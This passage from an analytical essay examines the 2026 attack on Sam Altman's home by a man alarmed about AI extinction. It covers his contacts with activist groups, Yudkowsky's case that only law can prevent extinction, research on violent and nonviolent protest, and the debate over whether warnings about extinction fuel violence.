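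PauseAI has an interest in playing down the connection, but its figures are specific enough for investigators to check. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, which PauseAI describes as its normal procedure for a banned user. The moderator stopped when the group realized investigators might need them.

Several months before the attack, he also approached Stop AI, whose founders had left PauseAI after a disagreement about whether to break the law in nonviolent protests. According to Stop AI, he introduced himself on its public forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

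An earlier case did involve someone who worked mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a 27-year-old cofounder of Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people." He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an internal dispute, in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI said it had removed him in 2025 and remained committed to nonviolence.

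All of this comes from other people's accounts of him. If they are accurate, he had lost faith in nonviolence but may still have believed that AI could be stopped. One case among the thousands of people who work on AI risk is little evidence of how common this reaction is, but it means people in the field can't assume that only outsiders would consider violence.

### Hopelessness or urgency

The writings attributed to Moreno-Gama are pessimistic. He called the development of AI "a race to the grave," according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. But most of the published quotations suggest he still had hope of changing the outcome. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The first part of the document was titled "Your Last Warning," and people usually give warnings only when they think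 somebody might listen. The writer also wanted others to follow him, and told Altman that if Altman lived, he should take it as a sign to redeem himself.

This sounds like urgency combined with a belief that violence would work. However, Villalobos was trying to show probable cause for an arrest and stated that the affidavit left out some of the known facts. An agent with that aim will quote a confession or a list of names sooner than a paragraph about despair, so the full document could give a different impression.

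It is also possible that he felt hopeless only about peaceful methods. Ward told the Associated Press (2026) that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures," and some research on protest weakly links violence to low confidence in what one's group can achieve. If he had tried peaceful advocacy and decided it was useless, hopelessness would be part of the explanation even though he still expected violence to succeed. But 34 messages on a server and a short visit to a forum are a very limited attempt at peaceful advocacy.

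One line in the document suggests a different motive. The writer stated that if he was going to call on others to commit crimes, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. A person who acts to prove his sincerity may not care much whether the act achieves anything. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, his stated reasons may explain little about why he did it.

The cause of the attack matters for preventing another one. Someone who has lost faith in peaceful campaigning might change his mind if he saw a campaign succeed. That wouldn't help much with someone who expects violence to work, because he needs to hear why it would fail. If the cause is psychosis, neither approach would treat it.

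### Yudkowsky's case for law

Three days after the attack, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He had been campaigning for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and some people claimed that anyone who believed his warnings should favor violence. He replied that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction even if everything he said about AI was true.

He argues that a ban on superintelligence must work everywhere. If superintelligence were legal only in Iceland, a data center there could still kill everyone on Earth. Stopping one person or company therefore achieves very little. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the lab down tomorrow, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have bought. If a researcher quit, somebody else would make a similar discovery, perhaps a few months later.

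Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success counts. If activists stop one coal-fired power station, the world ends up slightly cooler. But he argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would make everyone die a little later, not save 5% of humanity. He doesn't think the delay would even be 5%, because research doesn't speed up or slow down in proportion to the number of people doing it.

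He compared a violent activist to a parent who kills puppies because a child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, whether the parent is 50% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis. A commenter thought this would fail to persuade the people who most needed persuading. An attacker presumably believes that Altman is part of the cause, so a closer comparison would be a father who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from returning. Smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers wouldn't save her.

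The alternative he proposed also involves force. Under the treaty he supports, governments would gather the specialized chips used for the largest AI systems into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. If a country built a secret data center and diplomacy failed, the others should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. Critics have accused him of hypocrisy. He answered that ordinary people see a large difference between law and individual violence because they can learn what the law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it. He wanted Altman to have nothing to fear except a law that applied to everyone and that Altman could easily follow.

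One commenter accepted that predictable force is better than chaotic force but denied that governments always use force predictably. Parliament fought Charles I in the English Civil War because, in the commenter's view, the king was the one breaking the established rules. Governments also make exceptions for themselves and punish people arbitrarily. This is a fair objection to a general theory of legitimate force, but it does much less to justify attacking a businessman in a country where people can still vote, sue, protest and lobby.

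The claim that everyone is replaceable is probably too strong, since a few founders seem to have affected when and how companies built AI. But an attack also affects the chance of a lawful solution. Suppose a treaty has a 2% chance of saving humanity, and the public reaction to a violent attack lowers that chance to 1.8%. In expectation, 16.6 million more people would die, even if the attack itself hurt nobody.

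*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written before the attack, describes many ways violence could backfire. Politicians would cancel meetings with anyone connected to the cause. Frightened executives might hurry to finish their systems, end outside audits and treat worried employees as security threats. China's government, which doesn't tolerate violence by private groups, might refuse to deal with the movement, and an international agreement would probably need China. The essay adds that things can always get worse. For example, raising the risk of extinction from 98% to 99% would halve humanity's chance of survival.

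The essay also predicts that a single violent act would probably brand the whole movement as extremist permanently. That hasn't happened. Five months after the attack on Altman's home, Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience, and politicians were still willing to repeat such warnings in public. The movement may have been lucky, since nobody was hurt and its leaders condemned the attack at once. A killing could have a very different effect, and nobody knows how many more people would have listened in September if the April attack hadn't happened.

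A commenter raised a different doubt about such essays, which is that weak arguments in them can spread unchallenged because people who favor violence won't reply to correct them. The essay's author admitted not presenting the opposing case at its strongest, for fear that somebody would quote it out of context. That was a reasonable precaution, but it leaves readers with a list of possible harms and no estimate of how likely each one is.

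### Doubts about whether law can work

Some people agree with Yudkowsky about violence but think a treaty would fail too. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons, then ran a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. Nuclear powers avoided war mainly because each expected to be destroyed in return, whereas a government may believe it can win a race to superintelligence. Computer chips are also harder to monitor than enriched uranium, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. A treaty that only honest countries obeyed could give the lead to the least trustworthy governments.

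Defenders of an AI treaty have answers to some of these objections. North Korea took 21 years after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to test a nuclear weapon, and they argue that even half that delay would be valuable with AI. They also think governments would behave very differently if they believed superintelligence would kill their own citizens. Yudkowsky pointed out that many people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons.

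He also reported a small success, which fell far short of a treaty but showed that somebody in politics was listening. Supporters of a national ban on new data centers had asked for his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad. They later added a provision to the proposed law against exporting the chips to countries without similar rules.

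If the skeptics are right about treaties, Yudkowsky's title is wrong, because law can't prevent extinction either. His case against violence would still hold, because the failure of one method doesn't make another one work. But in Wright's experiments, students turned to disruptive protest when they believed the official route was completely closed. A writer who dismisses every lawful plan could therefore do more harm than one who gives a very high P(doom) but describes something a citizen can do.

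### What research on protest shows

Yudkowsky wrote that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, especially in states with functioning police, but he didn't cite a study. The evidence that peaceful protest helps is fairly good, but the evidence that violence backfires is more mixed.

Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined earlier studies of how a movement's tactics affect support from people outside it. Nonviolence raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had learned about a nonviolent movement would be more supportive than one from the comparison group about 57% of the time. Violence changed support by −0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. An average near zero can still include cases in which violence did serious damage and others in which it helped. Movements also need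 more than public support to win.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. These campaigns tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, which is very different from persuading several governments to regulate a technology. The violent campaigns may also have had worse odds from the start, if groups turned to violence because a brutal government had already crushed peaceful protest. Chenoweth later reported that both kinds of campaign had become much less successful since 2010, though nonviolent ones still did better.

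Omar Wasow (2020) found that in the United States in the 1960s, white voters who lived near nonviolent protests led by Black activists became more likely to vote for Democrats, while violent protests pushed white voters toward Republicans. He used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, to help separate the effect of the violence from its causes. He concluded that the Democrats would probably have won the 1968 presidential election without the violence that followed Martin Luther King's murder. But Ryan Enos and colleagues (2019) found that local voters supported more spending on public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Voters seem to see some riots as a reason for reform and others as a reason for more police.

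Riots involve thousands of people, so they are a poor model for an attack by one man with a firebomb. Max Abrahms (2006) judged that 28 groups designated by the US government as terrorist organizations had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. Many of the 28 groups had extreme goals that peaceful methods might not have achieved either, so the low figure doesn't show how much violence reduced their chances.

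Some commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distrust this entire literature. One argued that violent groups that win can intimidate people into not calling them violent, and that academics would hesitate to publish a paper concluding that violent protest works. The commenter also mentioned that some former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, later got good university jobs. Another replied that its members' careers don't show whether the group achieved its aims.

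A third commenter had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier and put the chance that peaceful protests work at 90%, the chance that violent ones don't work at 80%, and the chance that violent ones backfire at only 40%. These estimates seem about right given the studies above. Someone can choose peaceful protest without believing that violence always destroys a cause, because peaceful protest probably helps and violence probably doesn't, even before considering the harm to victims.

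### "It wouldn't work" and "it's wrong"

Many readers were uncomfortable with how much of Yudkowsky's essay was about effectiveness, because someone who opposes murder on the grounds that it wouldn't help sounds as though he might support it if it did. One critic wrote that Yudkowsky's views gave him only one logical objection to smaller acts of violence, which was that they were less effective than an international ban, and that they therefore justified violence of any kind.

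The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence is both immoral and ineffective, and would be immoral even if it were effective. But he thought the complaint about Yudkowsky was absurd. He argued that people talk about effectiveness because it's less obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that firebombing a family's home is wrong. He added that people don't normally have to list every reason for not committing a crime to prove that they wouldn't commit it.

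Yudkowsky deliberately emphasized that violence wouldn't work, because he expected some people to dismiss any appeal to his side's good morals and thought this argument could persuade people with any morals or none. That choice makes sense for readers who are hostile critics, or for a young man who already thinks ordinary morality doesn't apply at the end of the world.

Still, the complaint has some force, because someone convinced that a particular attack would work could answer Yudkowsky's argument but not Mowshowitz's. Yudkowsky's own ethical injunctions were meant to address this weakness, and the essay would have been stronger if he had relied on them more. The unilateralist's curse adds to the danger, since any one of thousands of frightened people could decide to act alone.

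Mowshowitz's absolute rule against violence is also hard to defend as a claim about all of history. Several of his readers replied that revolutions and states themselves rest on violence, and he made an exception for governments enforcing the law. The rule is much easier to defend when it applies only to people worried about AI in a democracy, and a rule with no exceptions is harder to argue one's way around.

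### Whether to speak plainly about extinction

After the attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed the activist groups for years, made the case most carefully. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence, and that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent shouldn't be surprised when someone goes to extremes. She didn't accuse PauseAI's leaders of advocating violence.

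Warnings about AI plausibly influenced the attacker, since he wrote about "our impending extinction" and must have got the idea from somewhere, whatever his mental state. But a psychotic person may fix on whatever frightening subject is in the news, and a different subject might have led to a different victim. We can't tell from one case whether warnings about AI increase the total amount of violence or only influence who is targeted. Mowshowitz noted that threats against public figures had been rising across American politics, which needs an explanation unrelated to AI.

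Other critics went further and said the belief itself implies violence. According to one version, anyone who thinks Altman is likely to cause human extinction must consider killing him justified, and if they condemn it, they are either cowards or lying about their beliefs. Mowshowitz collected many of these remarks, some of which taunted people for not being violent. Yudkowsky told impressionable young readers to notice who was doing the taunting. He thought people on the other side wouldn't encourage violence if they expected it to hurt them. He also pointed out that a prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone isn't false just because it has inconvenient implications or some people react badly to it.

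He had considered the problem in his April 2022 post on dying with dignity, where an imaginary questioner asks whether it's unwise to speak plainly when fools may be driven to desperation. He answered that people should be able to discuss their situation openly, even if some listeners then did unhelpful things, rather than die in silence for fear of being overheard. He also thought speakers should leave such listeners an easy way to back down, and he used the post's April Fools' date to provide one.

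Part of that answer is out of date. In 2022 he also reasoned that there were no plans left for panicking people to disrupt, but by 2026 he had one, an international treaty, and he believed that violence had already harmed it. By his own account, then, a desperate listener can do more damage now than when he first decided to speak plainly. But the benefits of speaking plainly have also grown, since governments are unlikely to agree to a treaty against a danger that nobody will describe to them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he accepted that leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, but not that they can always succeed, given how common mental illness is. He thought society shouldn't let one madman's possible reaction decide what everyone else may discuss.

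Mowshowitz thought it was fine for people to state a P(doom) or to say that superintelligence would kill everyone, if they believed it. He wanted people to stop calling AI developers evil or "mass murderers" and saying that the companies had brought the violence on themselves. The protest surveys give some support for drawing the line there, because they found a link between contempt and violence. One reader objected that people can't separate a warning about consequences from moral blame so neatly, because we blame drunk drivers for deaths they never intended. That's true, but a campaigner can blame a company for recklessness without saying that its staff deserve to be hurt.

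PauseAI reached the opposite conclusion to Weiss-Blatt, arguing that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements they would be isolated and desperate, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing mattered more after the attack, to "give people something other than violence to do." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping such groups in with extremists. He thought ignoring their concerns could breed resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behavior.

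Moreno-Gama's case doesn't settle the argument. Both groups had told him that violence was unacceptable, and if the charges are true, he attacked Altman's home anyway. But he had barely taken part in either group. He never attended a PauseAI event, where he might have made friends who noticed that something was wrong. PauseAI's moderators had warned him over one message, and Stop AI's had given him a one-word answer. When someone posts a question like his, a forum could have somebody reply privately to ask why they want to know.
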